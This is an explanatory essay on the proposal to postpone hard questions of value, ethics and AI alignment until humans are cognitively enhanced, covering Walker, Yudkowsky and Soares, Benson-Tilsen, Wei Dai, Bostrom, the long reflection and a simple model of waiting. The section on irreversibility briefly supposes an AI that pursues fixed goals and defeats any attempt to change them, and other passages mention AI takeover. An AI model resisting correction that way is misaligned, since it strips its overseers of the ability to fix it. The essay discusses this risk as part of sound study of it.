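# Postponing unsolved philosophical and value questions until humans are cognitively enhanced

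## The strategy, its versions and the basic terms

The postponement strategy is a proposal to put off answering questions about value, ethics and the design of artificial intelligence that may be too hard for people now alive. Its supporters would avoid irreversible decisions that depend on the answers, and meanwhile use genetics, neuroscience or computing to produce people who think better than anyone does today, who would then take up the questions. An earlier form of the idea appeared in academic philosophy in the early 2000s, but the people who argue for it now mostly write about the dangers of AI.

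In a hypothetical country, engineers are about to finish an AI that will plan the economy and, in time, the settlement of other planets. They have to decide what it should value, so the government consults its philosophers, who disagree. Some want the AI to bring about as much happiness as possible, even if that means an enormous number of barely contented people. Others would prefer a smaller population living very well. A few object that nobody has considered the happiness of pigs or of the AI itself. They all accept the same forecasts and have read the same books, so another survey or another year of seminars seems unlikely to bring them to agreement. An official then suggests delaying the project until the country has better philosophers, which would require cognitive enhancement because the best living philosophers have already been consulted.

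### Questions that data do not settle

The philosophers in that room face a conceptual problem: a question that data and known methods do not settle.

One example is how to compare populations of different sizes. Suppose world A has 10 billion people with a welfare of 80 each, on a scale where 0 is a life of neutral value, and world B has 1 trillion people at 1 each. B has more total welfare (1 trillion against 800 billion), but A has the higher average. Many people find it hard to accept that B is better, yet ranking worlds by their average also has an unappealing result. If A had an additional billion happy people at 60 each, its average would fall to about 78, and it would count as a worse world. Philosophers are still proposing new answers. In the podcast interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, the philosopher William MacAskill offers a "saturation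 view" as an answer to some of the worst dilemmas of this kind.

Another example is the question of which beings matter morally. Counting a crab's neurons or listing an AI system's components doesn't settle whether the crab or the system feels anything, or how much its feelings should weigh against ours. Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, says in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that protecting the welfare of AI systems may depend on a good understanding of consciousness, which is notoriously hard to get.

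The last example is the question of what alignment should aim at. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend, or goals that are good. These two aims can conflict, since a machine that does exactly what a cruel owner wants meets only the first. Much of alignment is engineering, which experiments can advance, but experiments will not settle whose wishes should count, or whether the machine should follow the wishes people have now or the ones they would have after long thought. There is also no agreed moral theory for engineers to use. Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, finds serious problems in the three usual candidates: consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes, deontology, which judges them by duties, and virtue ethics, which starts from good character.

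Philosophers have methods: they build arguments, look for counterexamples and answer objections. Dai pictures the result as an exponentially growing tree of arguments, counterarguments and further replies. If every argument and reply drew three replies, the tenth round alone would contain 59,049. Nobody knows how much of the tree a person must explore to solve a problem, and philosophers who have read the same part of it still disagree about the correct conclusion.

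### How much smarter

Supporters of the strategy often state their targets in IQ points or standard deviations. An IQ score places a person's results on reasoning, vocabulary and memory tasks relative to those of other people of the same age. Test makers fix the average at 100. The standard deviation (SD) is the usual unit of spread in a population, and on IQ scales one SD is 15 points. If scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115, and high scores become rare very quickly:

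| SDs above the mean | IQ | Rarity on a bell curve | Expected number among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 130 | 1 in 44 | 180 million |
| 3 | 145 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| 4 | 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 250,000 |
| 6 | 190 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 7 | 205 | 1 in 780 billion | 0.01 |

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on what he calls human intelligence amplification, aims for the bottom row. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he wants to create many people 7 SDs above the mean. Among the roughly 100 billion humans ever born, the curve predicts about an eighth of one such person.

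No test measures IQ in that range. Test makers calibrate scores on samples of a few thousand people, and a sample of 2,000 contains two or three people above 145. Scores far above that are extrapolations, so "7 SDs" describes how rare a person would be if the bell curve held at extremes where nobody has checked it. IQ ranks people and does not measure ability in units, so a score of 205 does not show whether someone could settle population ethics. Benson-Tilsen grants that IQ is a very imperfect proxy for problem-solving ability, but considers it good enough to work with. The virtues he wants include philosophical problem-solving, creativity, wisdom, taste and judgement, several of which IQ tests do not try to measure.

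Cognitive enhancement is anything that raises a person's ability to think, remember and solve problems above what it would otherwise have been. Strong enhancement produces many people whose ability matches or exceeds the highest seen so far. Benson-Tilsen supports removing lead from water pipes, which helps children think, but he doubts that it would do much to raise the highest level of human ability.

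Researchers have proposed several routes to enhancement:

- In embryo selection, prospective parents choose among several embryos by polygenic score, a number that predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants.
- Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, or of cells that give rise to eggs or sperm, so that the child carries the change throughout the body.
- Adult gene editing would make similar changes in the brain cells of a grown person.
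- Brain interfaces use electrodes to link a brain to a computer, to another brain, or to distant parts of itself.
- Neural transplantation would add laboratory-grown neurons to a living brain.
- Uploading, also called whole brain emulation, means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as software, which engineers could then speed up or modify.

### Three versions of the strategy

People who favour waiting for better minds disagree about what should wait.

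Mark Walker, a philosopher then at the University of Toronto, considers the traditional questions of philosophy in *Prolegomena to Any Future Philosophy* (2002). He takes the discipline's old ambition to be absolute knowledge, a final theory of everything. He suggests that if humans are not capable of this, the remedy may be to make better philosophers rather than to lower philosophy's ambition. Delay does little harm here, because nobody has to stop building anything while these questions remain open. Walker also discusses the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, who called for a moratorium on grand theories of what exists and how we know it. On Walker's reading, Putnam would set such questions aside until better times, which is close to pure postponement.

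Walker's argument, however, fits the strategy imperfectly. His "super-intelligent beings" would be as far above us in intelligence as we are above apes. They could be genetically altered humans, selectively bred humans or supercomputers, and a machine would serve his purpose as well as a human. He also argues only that the option exists and leaves open whether anyone should take it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have the narrower and more urgent aim of postponing superintelligence until someone has solved alignment. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about the danger of superintelligence, meaning a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. The bar is slightly higher in the introduction to Clearer Thinking's podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), which refers to systems that could outperform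 all humans across every cognitive task.

Yudkowsky and Soares make their case for enhancement on the book's companion website, If Anyone Builds It, under *Why would making humans smarter help?* They think the alignment problem is solvable, but that people today are poor at telling a real solution from an attractive wrong one. They compare this to alchemists, who reliably fooled themselves even though knowing how to turn lead into gold ought to feel different from merely believing that you know. Unlike the alchemists' mistakes, a mistake about superintelligence might wipe out humanity, leaving no second try. They therefore hope above all for researchers with accurate confidence, who succeed whenever they expect to succeed. They set no IQ target, but speak of people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann.

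In Yudkowsky and Soares's plan, something like a pause, which is an enforced halt to the development of more capable AI, has to come first, with the AI companies shut down. Enhanced researchers would then have years or decades to work. Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly reject the idea that such people could win a race against companies building unaligned systems. The policy proposal Keep the Future Human gives an example of a milder pause, in which the US government tells companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 computing operations and opens talks with other countries about doing the same.

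Benson-Tilsen shares this goal and gives philosophy a larger part in reaching it. He expects that a safe passage to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board) will require solving philosophical problems that the current population can't solve "given the available time (some decades)". His claim is about speed, so ordinary philosophers could still solve these problems in a few centuries. Yudkowsky and Soares call enhancement the most promising of many options they would like humanity to explore, but Benson-Tilsen is convinced that it is the only way forward.

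Some of his hopes don't depend on anyone solving alignment. Writing as tsvibt (2025), he argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that a world with millions of geniuses already curing cancer and ageing would have less reason to gamble on AGI. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the companion website to If Anyone Builds It, makes the same point and adds that smarter people might design better treaties and institutions. These benefits would come from enhancement in general, so a society could have them without postponing any philosophical questions.

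The remaining version, associated with Wei Dai, is the broadest. Even an AI that faithfully served its users would be serving people who are confused about their values and may be easily persuaded to adopt worse ones. Dai therefore wants progress on metaethics, which asks what moral claims are and whether anything makes them true, and on metaphilosophy, which asks what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it succeed. He thinks that without a long pause, perhaps of several decades, at least one serious risk besides AI takeover will probably remain unsolved. For instance, he thinks that defending people against persuasion by AI may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take decades or longer, judging by the pace of metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics.

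How far Dai himself relies on enhancement is less clear. Another member of the Effective Altruism Forum summarized his position as "your plan A is an AI pause (+ human intelligence enhancement)" and asked for his plan B. Dai quoted the remark and answered the question without disputing the description. It fits other things he has written, such as his comment that the vast majority of people lack both the "hardware" (raw cognitive capacity) and the "software" (a reasonable philosophical tradition) to reflect well on their values. But in July 2026 Dai listed eight human flaws, among them poor calibration, status-seeking and being easy to manipulate, and called them bottlenecks that seem hard to fix even with intelligence enhancement. His main hope now is that humanity will continue the slow and rather mysterious self-correction it has managed so far. Dai therefore seems to support postponement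 firmly and accept enhancement as part of the plan, while doubting that enhancement would be enough.

### What has to be true

For the versions concerned with AI, the strategy works only if five things hold.

1. The questions can wait. Nobody may bring about lock-in, a decision or arrangement that later generations cannot undo, before the answers arrive. Walker's questions meet this condition easily. For the others, someone has to keep a pause in force.

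2. Intelligence is what is missing. The "Long Reflection", an older proposal that humanity should think at length before making irreversible choices, seems to Dai to imply that we mainly lack time. He suspects that motives are a large part of the trouble, because in practice morality is a status game that discourages careful philosophy in most places. To people who say that we need wisdom and better values more than cleverness, tsvibt replies that wisdom and judgement are difficult cognitive tasks too, and that values depend on understanding.

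3. Enhancement is feasible in time. In 2002 Walker expected the expertise to engineer larger-brained humans within 5 to 25 years. Yudkowsky and Soares find it "very uncertain" whether their plan would work out. Children with altered genomes would also have to grow up before they could help.

4. Enhanced people keep our values. The danger is value drift, a change in what people care about that their earlier selves would not accept as a correction. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans come "pre-aligned" and that modest enhancement would leave their basic motives alone. Benson-Tilsen considers drift a much greater danger with uploads than with the biological routes.

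5. Others accept their answers. Most people would be unable to check the reasoning for themselves. Dai thinks an adequate account of how to reflect on values would have to be so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it. tsvibt expects the sheer number of obviously abler people to carry weight, at least when they warn against building AGI. A warning is easier to accept on trust than a theory of what everyone should value, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that it would be reasonable to worry about a power grab by the enhanced.

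## Which questions can be left for later

In the last chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued for leaving some hard questions to better minds. He started from a colleague's joke that the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of accomplishing something important, and that he didn't.

The joke rests on Bostrom's view that a discovery is valuable because it makes information available earlier than it would otherwise have been. If a mathematician proves a theorem in 2014 that somebody else would have proved in 2024, the world gains ten years' use of the theorem. If nobody needs it in those ten years, the gain is small. An early answer is worth a lot only if people use it straight away or build on it in other work that is important and urgent.

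Bostrom then predicts that superintelligence, "or even just moderately enhanced human intelligence", would outdo today's thinkers at fundamental questions in science and philosophy. He therefore suggests postponing some of the eternal questions "for a little while" and working to increase the chance that we will have "competent successors" at all. In a note he says that some of the best minds would do more good elsewhere, but that he doesn't want everyone to give up pure mathematics or philosophy.

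In *Superintelligence 29*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, one participant objected that the hardest questions in the book are themselves philosophical questions about value, and argued that a world dictator who wanted to reduce the risk of extinction should slow science down until philosophy caught up. The participant is right about where the difficulty lies, but Bostrom never proposes to postpone all of philosophy. He wants people to work on problems that must be solved before AI becomes superintelligent, and what such an AI should value is clearly one of them. However, the chapter doesn't sort the questions into urgent and non-urgent ones, so people can use its argument to put off almost anything.

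The economist Robin Hanson argued for postponing work on AI risk itself in AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He reasoned that we will know more about the problem later and that resources spent now can't be used for other things, so spending them now needs a compelling reason. But postponing a question is safe only if people can tell when its deadline is approaching. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A member of the reading group replied that overcrowding on Mars would come with clear warning signs, whereas the moment when safety research becomes possible might pass unnoticed or arrive too late.

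### Sorting the questions

A question has a deadline if someone is going to take an irreversible step whose merits depend on the answer. Many of philosophy's oldest questions have no deadline. Nobody is about to do anything irreversible that depends on whether numbers exist, or on the final theory of everything that Walker hoped for. The question of how best to populate other galaxies can also wait, as long as nobody sets out to settle them first. The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), has calculated that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of its future.

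The makers of a powerful AI must settle its goals in advance if they can't change them afterwards. They must also settle some questions about how it should reason. Bostrom gives the example of blackmail. Blackmailers have no reason to threaten an AI known to refuse all threats, but an AI that gives in to credible threats attracts them, and once a threat has arrived it is too late to adopt the better policy. He is less worried about the assumptions an AI starts from when it weighs evidence, because he expects that with enough data, most reasonable assumptions will lead to similar conclusions. Its makers could therefore leave much of the theory of knowledge unfinished, but would have to be more careful with decision theory.

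With other questions, delay amounts to an answer in practice. A government can take no view on whether chickens suffer, but its farmers will still either keep them in cages this year or not. Companies that run AI systems without knowing whether those systems feel anything are in the same position. So is a society that postpones deciding whether to abolish ageing, because people who die in the meantime won't benefit if it later decides to do so. In these cases people need an interim policy, which they can choose without first answering the underlying question. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that crabs feel pain (the figure is invented). Stunning them before boiling costs a restaurant little and spares them a great deal of pain if they can feel it.

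These groups overlap. How much a crab's pain matters is an interim question for a restaurant, but it has a deadline if engineers are about to build the answer into an AI that will run the world's fisheries permanently.

### A model of waiting

For questions with a deadline, the case for waiting depends on how likely the wait is to be cut short. A small model with invented numbers shows how much this likelihood matters.

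Suppose people who decide now have a 10% chance of getting the answer right (p = 0.1), while enhanced people would have a 60% chance (q = 0.6) but won't be ready for 40 years (W = 40). Each year until then, there is a chance h that somebody forces an irreversible decision. If a forced decision counts as a failure, waiting succeeds with probability (1 − h)^W × q, and is better than deciding now whenever that exceeds p.

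At h = 3%, the wait has about a 30% chance of lasting the full 40 years, so waiting succeeds with probability 0.18, compared with 0.1 for deciding now. At h = 10%, waiting succeeds with probability only 0.009. The two options are equally likely to succeed when h is about 4.4%.

In this model, how soon the enhanced people arrive matters more than how often they are right. If they were right 90% of the time instead of 60%, the break-even point would rise only from 4.4% to 5.3%. If they arrived in 20 years instead of 40, it would rise from 4.4% to 8.6%.

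The model understates the case for waiting because it leaves out any thinking people do in the meantime. They could postpone the irreversible decision and still work on the question, so that they had today's best answer ready if someone forced a decision. The chance of success would then be (1 − h)^W × q + [1 − (1 − h)^W] × p.

| Yearly chance of a forced decision | Chance the wait lasts 40 years | Decide now | Wait without working | Wait and work |
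|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 3% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 4.4% | 17% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.10 | 0.009 | 0.11 |

Working on the questions while waiting beats deciding now in every row, and always will if enhanced people are more likely to be right and a forced decision is no worse than one made today. So the choice is how to divide effort between answering the questions and preventing a forced decision. A foundation might have enough money either to double p to 0.2 by funding philosophy now or to lower h by one percentage point by funding diplomacy. If h is 3%, both options raise the chance of success to about 0.32. If h is 10%, philosophy raises it to 0.21 and diplomacy only to 0.11. Bostrom's advice to leave philosophy for later is therefore weakest when time is short.

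Several other simplifications make waiting look better than it is. The enhanced people may arrive late or never. Whoever forces the decision may be a general or a company director with no interest in what philosophers have prepared. The model also scores every failure as zero, though some failures would be much worse than others. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reprints Lukas Gloor's reply to the suggestion that people whose main concern is to prevent terrible futures should leave moral philosophy to wiser descendants. Gloor argues that if thoughtful, altruistic people end up in control, most of the terrible futures have already been avoided, and that the greater danger is things going badly wrong before then. He grants that keeping options open has some value. But someone mainly concerned with preventing terrible futures has reason to work now on making the forced decisions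 less disastrous, even if that adds nothing to the chance of a perfect answer.

### What counts as irreversible

Nobody can estimate h without first saying which decisions count as lock-in. Human extinction counts, because nobody would be left to reverse it. An AI that pursued fixed goals and could defeat any attempt to change them would come close. A constitution that needs a three-quarters majority to amend is much further from lock-in, since later generations can change it if enough of them want to.

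Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, argue that writers on the far future exaggerate how easily small errors become permanent. Some of these writers worry, for example, that the first country or company to reach resources in space will keep them indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib answer that first owners rarely stay dominant. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade moved resources to people who could make better use of them, inventors found substitutes, and the American government broke up Standard Oil.

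This is good evidence about property in a society where the state is stronger than any company. It is weaker evidence about an AI that could overpower the state, and it has no bearing on extinction. Goldstein and Salib expect liberal institutions to need updating, "perhaps radically", for instance because AI voters might be easy to copy. If they are right about most decisions, though, the case for postponement is weaker, because people who can easily correct their mistakes have less reason to wait for better minds before they act. Postponement is most useful where a mistake would be permanent and people can delay the decision for decades.

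### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have proposed a much longer wait, which doesn't depend on enhancement. In this "long reflection", humanity would first bring the risk of extinction close to zero, then spend a long time working out what is valuable, and only afterwards make its largest irreversible choices, such as whether to settle the galaxy. MacAskill described his approach to the deepest moral questions as "punt it". He imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, that is the same share as seven hours of an eighty-year life.

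Proposals for civilisation to reflect on these questions rely mainly on time and treat enhancement as optional. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, wrote that civilisation would reflect "perhaps with the aid of improved cognitive ability". MacAskill said that higher IQs seemed "strictly good", other things being equal, and listed empathy and better knowledge of the world alongside them. Ord points out that people have made great moral progress over the past three thousand years, often when only a few scattered people were free to think about moral questions. He would let that untidy process continue, ideally for thousands of years, and is wary of giving it a formal structure.

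Hanson (2021) harshly criticised the idea in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion of his post, quotes his two main objections. The first is that millions of small, related choices about work, family or technology normally add up to practically irreversible changes within a few decades, and preventing such changes for centuries would take what amounts to a world government. The second is that people raised in such a static world would come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every attempt, and the reflection might never end, producing the lock-in it was meant to prevent.

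In his comments on Dai's essay about humanity's slow self-correction, Ord calls this a straw man and says that neither he nor MacAskill ever proposed banning all new technology or all change. They would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until people could establish that the risk was low or find a safer version. Someone in the forum discussion likewise suggested allowing changes that are hard to reverse and forbidding only those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. Another participant replied that, with unlimited resources, nothing short of extinction may be irreversible in principle. Someone would then have to decide how many resources a reversal could require before the change is forbidden.

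Ord's narrower proposal avoids the objection about everyday change, because governments could forbid a few kinds of AI training or space launch without controlling how people dress or whom they marry. The fear of a permanent regime is harder to dismiss. Some defenders of the long reflection point out that humans lived for tens of thousands of years with little technological change, so a slower world would not be unnatural. But this also supports Hanson's suspicion that people could get used to a slower world and stay in it.

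People might also think less clearly during the wait. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* starts from the possibility that a ban on settling space, and hostility to growth, would eventually stop economic growth. Commerce and engineering reward people who understand the world, and the essay suggests that the habits of careful thought they encourage carry over into moral philosophy. In a stagnant economy, one group can gain only if another loses, so people would put more effort into political fights and use moral arguments to win them. The evidence is thin. It includes Japan's centuries of near-isolation, which led to no great intellectual advance that the author knows of, and a contrast between universities and private firms. The worry also applies much less to a forty-year delay in building superintelligence, because the rest of the economy could grow during that time.

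Ord would have humanity deal with the urgent dangers first and then reflect. Dai doubts that humanity can be secure before it has corrected most of its flaws, since it might stop reflecting too early out of overconfidence, or drift towards a bad outcome without noticing. Ord expects such problems to develop slowly enough for people to learn about them along the way. Both intend their proposals to come before superintelligence.

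### Whether enhancement takes the answers for granted

Critics also say the long reflection is circular. *Long reflection*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Hanson and Felix Stocker with the point that irreversible decisions about space, global government and cognitive enhancement are "precisely the decisions meant to be made during the long reflection". This is a bigger problem for the postponement strategy, which deliberately puts enhancement before the answers.

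The directors of a programme to produce better moral philosophers would have to choose which traits to select for. If they selected only for reasoning ability, they would be assuming that ethics is mainly a matter of reasoning. If they also selected for empathy, as MacAskill's list might suggest, their philosophers might give suffering more weight than justice or honesty, and a critic could fairly say that the directors had biased the result.

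People who want to enhance humans first also have to decide whom to alter. Choosing one embryo means not implanting others, which is a grave wrong if embryos have the moral status of persons but a minor matter otherwise. It also brings a different child into existence instead of making the same child cleverer, and population ethicists disagree about whether that benefits anyone.

Uploading is the hardest case for this strategy because it raises questions of moral status before the enhanced people who were supposed to answer them exist. Engineers will have run, paused and deleted faulty versions before the first uploaded philosopher can say anything about consciousness. If those versions could suffer, the research may have involved cruelty, and if they were persons, deleting them may have been killing.

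A natural reply is that humans have always faced this circular problem. Parents and teachers decide which traits to encourage in children without proof of which traits are best, and the children sometimes grow up to reject what they learned. MacAskill gives a similar example in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) of a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but can still see that a good education will keep options open. He borrows the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", things that rational people want whatever else they want. These include intelligence, health, freedom of thought and material wealth. On this view, a programme could raise intelligence without first deciding what intelligence is for.

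Postponing value questions works for the bare choice to raise intelligence, which people with very different values can support. But their support doesn't settle what to do with embryos or faulty uploads, because wanting to be cleverer doesn't commit anyone to a view about what may be done to others to achieve it. Choosing a child's genome is also harder to undo than educating the child. A grown child can give up a parent's religion, but can't choose to have been born with a different genome.

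Provisional answers may still be enough for some routes to enhancement. An adult who volunteers for a temporary treatment can stop if the results are bad, and the large questions stay open. Embryo selection is harder because nobody can reverse it for the child. A society could limit the damage by starting with few children and letting parents choose by different criteria, so that one mistaken idea of a good mind didn't shape a whole generation. Provisional answers are least adequate for uploading, because nobody could make amends to a mind that had suffered and been deleted.

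Even where each step is reversible, the order of the steps can affect where people end up. One commenter on Dai's essay observes that everything a person learns changes how they understand what they learn next, so someone who reads Western philosophy before Eastern philosophy might reach different values from someone who does the opposite. The commenter suggests avoiding pushing any set of values to its limit and starting with changes that almost everyone accepts, such as ending poverty. The commenter also considers tying later generations to the values of 2026, but concedes that earlier civilisations would have done the same to preserve the obedience of wives.

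The circle therefore doesn't defeat the strategy, but it does mean that some questions can't be postponed. Before a programme starts, unenhanced people will need at least a workable view of what they owe to embryos, to children who can't consent and to copies of minds. They can leave the final theory of value open for longer, provided that the programme doesn't breed or train its thinkers to reach one particular theory.

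## Whether philosophical problems are hard because we are not intelligent enough

Waiting for more able people makes sense only if a question remains open because we lack the ability to answer it. Walker suspects that this is true of philosophical questions. Philosophy's old ambition of a final theory seemed reasonable while people believed that human minds had a divine origin. If human minds instead evolved from an ape's by natural selection, it would take a good deal of luck for them to be capable of reaching such a theory.

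Walker describes four responses to the gap between what philosophers want to know and what humans may be capable of knowing:

- Philosophers can lower their aims. The pragmatist John Dewey, for example, gave them the job of "breaking the crust of convention".
- They can carry on regardless. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel accepts that we will get only a little of the truth, but thinks we should go on wanting all of it.
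- They can deny that there is a gap, as Walker takes another American philosopher, Donald Davidson, to do.
- They can try to make better philosophers.

Walker calls the last option "inflationism", because its supporters would inflate philosophers' abilities instead of deflating their ambitions. Bertrand Russell allowed for it in 1912, when he wrote that some profound questions must remain insoluble to us unless our powers become "of a quite different order". Torres quotes Russell in *The Future of Philosophy is CYBORG* and offers an analogy. Ted spends years lifting weights so that he can roll a one-ton boulder, and fails, when he would have done better to build a crane. Torres thinks most philosophers should stop working on problems that the best minds in history have failed to solve, and help to bring about enhancement instead.

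### Ideas beyond our reach

Sceptics usually ask whether we can justify what we believe. In Walker's example, astronomers prefer the big bang theory to the older idea that the universe has always looked much as it does now, and a sceptic objects that a demon could have planted the evidence. The astronomers might be wrong, but they can think of both theories. Walker is more interested in what he calls noetic scepticism, the worry that nobody could even think of the true hypothesis. If the correct theory of the universe began with a list of initial conditions far too long for any human to take in, more evidence wouldn't help people choose it, because they couldn't formulate it.

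Inflationism depends on this second worry, since a demon could fool enhanced astronomers too. Walker adds in *The rise of God-like beings* that a species can have such limits even if no other species is free of them. Chimpanzees, for example, would be unable to grasp some truths even if humans had never existed.

Davidson argued that we can make no sense of a mind that thinks in concepts wholly unlike ours, because nobody could translate its language into ours, and anything so untranslatable wouldn't count as a language. Walker points out that Davidson considered languages that translate fully in both directions and languages that translate in neither, but set aside, in a parenthesis, those that translate fully in only one. For example, an adult can put everything a five-year-old says into adult language, but the child can't do the same for the adult. Similarly, superintelligent beings might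 understand us completely while we followed only part of what they told each other.

The child is not an ideal example, because children grow up and learn the rest. Apes never will, but by Davidson's standard they have no language to translate. Walker builds on this point by noting that vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, so they pass on real information without having what Davidson would call a language. More intelligent beings might communicate in a way that is as far beyond language as language is beyond alarm calls. Davidson could then be right about every language without having shown that we can grasp everything. Walker doesn't claim to have refuted him, and the argument gives no reason to think that such beings are possible. If they were, the postponement strategy would have a new problem, since nobody else could follow their theory of value if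 it couldn't be translated into human language.

Nagel comes close to inflationism. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986) he wrote that the philosophical problems he was working on seemed to require "an order of intelligence wholly different from mine". Walker reads this as a remark about our species, though Nagel may only have been modest about his own intelligence.

Colin McGinn's *Problems in Philosophy* (1993) turned the same suspicion into a psychological hypothesis. McGinn, a philosopher, calls a question a "mystery" for a creature if the answer is an ordinary fact about the world that the creature's mind can't grasp. He imagines intelligent beings who can't conceive of empty space inside an object. They can squeeze and cut objects but can't explain how this is possible, because the explanation depends on gaps between particles. The question would seem to them a deep philosophical puzzle,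 although we find it easy.

McGinn suggests that humans are in this position with consciousness, the self, meaning, free will and knowledge. He first argued this about consciousness alone, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), and slowly and reluctantly extended it to the other problems. His conjecture is that we understand things by breaking them into parts that combine according to rules, as words combine into sentences and atoms into molecules. A sensation doesn't seem to consist of neurons in the way that a sentence consists of words, so this method fails. In *The Problem of Philosophy* (1994), McGinn compares our situation to our inability to fly by flapping our arms. His evidence is that philosophers have made little progress over many generations, keep returning to the same unsatisfactory options and feel a kind of mental cramp. He admits that this proves nothing and asks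 only that people take the hypothesis seriously.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that feeling baffled by a problem is little evidence about which theories we can reach. Physicists can't picture a particle in two places at once, but they can write down the equations and predict what it will do. We might likewise be able to find a true theory of consciousness, even if it never felt satisfying. The philosopher Diana Pérez also finds McGinn's argument from the structure of the mind inconclusive.

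Vlerick and Boudry's reply is less comforting for ethics. Physicists accept quantum mechanics despite its strangeness because its predictions come true. If someone proposed the correct theory of value and everyone found it absurd, no experiment would show them it was right.

### Whether there are answers to find

Enhanced people can't discover answers that don't exist, and anti-realists about ethics believe that there are no objective moral truths to discover. One commenter on Dai's post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* suspects that there is likewise no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences, and that people make it up from their surroundings and prior assumptions. In that case enhanced philosophers might never agree, and if they did, it might only be because they resembled one another. They could still help people find out what they want and whether their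 wishes are consistent. But another commenter concludes that if there are no right answers, we have all the more reason to decide which approaches we endorse before we hand the questions to anyone smarter, which is an argument against postponement.

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, David Chalmers (2014) has some sympathy with anti-realism about ethics, but notes that it doesn't explain why philosophers also disagree about whether anti-realism is true. That question presumably has an answer, and a great deal depends on it.

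Other questions may have no answer because they are confused. Vlerick and Boudry suggest that asking how mind emerges from matter may be like asking how an eternal soul enters and leaves a body. Chalmers thinks many debates about free will are partly verbal. If one person calls an action free when nobody forced it, and another only when nothing determined it, they can disagree about whether an action was free while agreeing on everything that happened. This is a smaller problem for the postponement strategy, because cleverer people might notice the confusion sooner. But Chalmers finds that a real dispute often remains after people have agreed on their terms, especially about what we ought to do.

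McGinn's hypothesis supports postponement less than it seems to. He classes ethics and politics as "issues", which people may dispute but no scientific theory could settle, rather than as mysteries. His argument therefore gives no reason to think that we need better minds to decide what an AI should value. He does count consciousness as a mystery, however, and people who want to know whether crabs or AI systems can suffer would like a theory of it.

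### Whether ability is the obstacle

Chalmers accepts that philosophers make progress. They have ruled out some theories, thought of new ones and learned a lot about how their arguments fit together. But he is disappointed that they haven't converged on answers to the big questions of their field as scientists have. In 2009, he and David Bourget sent thirty questions to about 2,000 professional philosophers, and 47% replied. Only one view, that there is an external world and we can know about it, got more than 80% support. In ethics, 26% favoured deontology, 24% consequentialism and 18% virtue ethics, and the rest gave some other answer.

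He also compares the 23 problems that the mathematician David Hilbert set in 1900 with the problems in Russell's 1912 book, *The Problems of Philosophy*. By 2014 mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved another seven, while philosophers had reached universal agreement on none of Russell's. The philosopher Daniel Stoljar is more optimistic and sees progress on reasonably many of the big questions. *Is There Progress in Philosophy?* disagrees with him, citing controversies about the mind that have hardly changed since the seventeenth century.

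Chalmers's immediate explanation is that philosophers can nearly always reject a premise with little consequence. Denying a plausible premise is an accepted position in philosophy, whereas chemists soon stop engaging with a colleague who denies a well-replicated observation. Philosophical arguments therefore tend to produce what Chalmers calls sophisticated disagreement, in which each side learns what else it must believe to escape the other's objections and adopts those beliefs.

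More intelligence would help philosophers find better arguments, but it would also help their opponents find better ways around them. Chalmers observes that the most able philosophers seem to disagree about as much as the others, though this is an impression rather than a measurement. We'd expect this pattern if ability weren't the main obstacle, but we'd also expect it if the problems were too hard for even the most able philosophers alive.

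Other explanations of philosophy's slow progress leave more or less for enhanced people to do:

| Possible reason for slow progress | What enhanced people could do about it |
|---|---|
| Questions leave philosophy for science once someone finds a way to settle them | Turn more questions into sciences |
| Relevant facts are missing | Design better experiments, though they would still have to wait for results |
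| Philosophers have no agreed way to settle disputes | Perhaps invent one |
| Philosophers gain by disagreeing, or are loyal to a school | Little, unless their motives also change |
| Too few people work on the question, or they have too little time | Work faster, though hiring more people would also help |
| Humans are not intelligent enough | Answer the question, if the gain in intelligence is large enough |
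| Humans have the wrong kind of mind | Nothing, unless enhancement gives them a different kind |

Several of these explanations are probably true at once. Chalmers thinks that someone who knew all the fundamental facts about nature and reasoned perfectly could work out every philosophical truth. He believes that in many of the hardest cases, we fall short because we don't reason well enough. This is encouraging for supporters of enhancement, but low intelligence isn't the only cause of poor reasoning. Others include vanity and lack of time.

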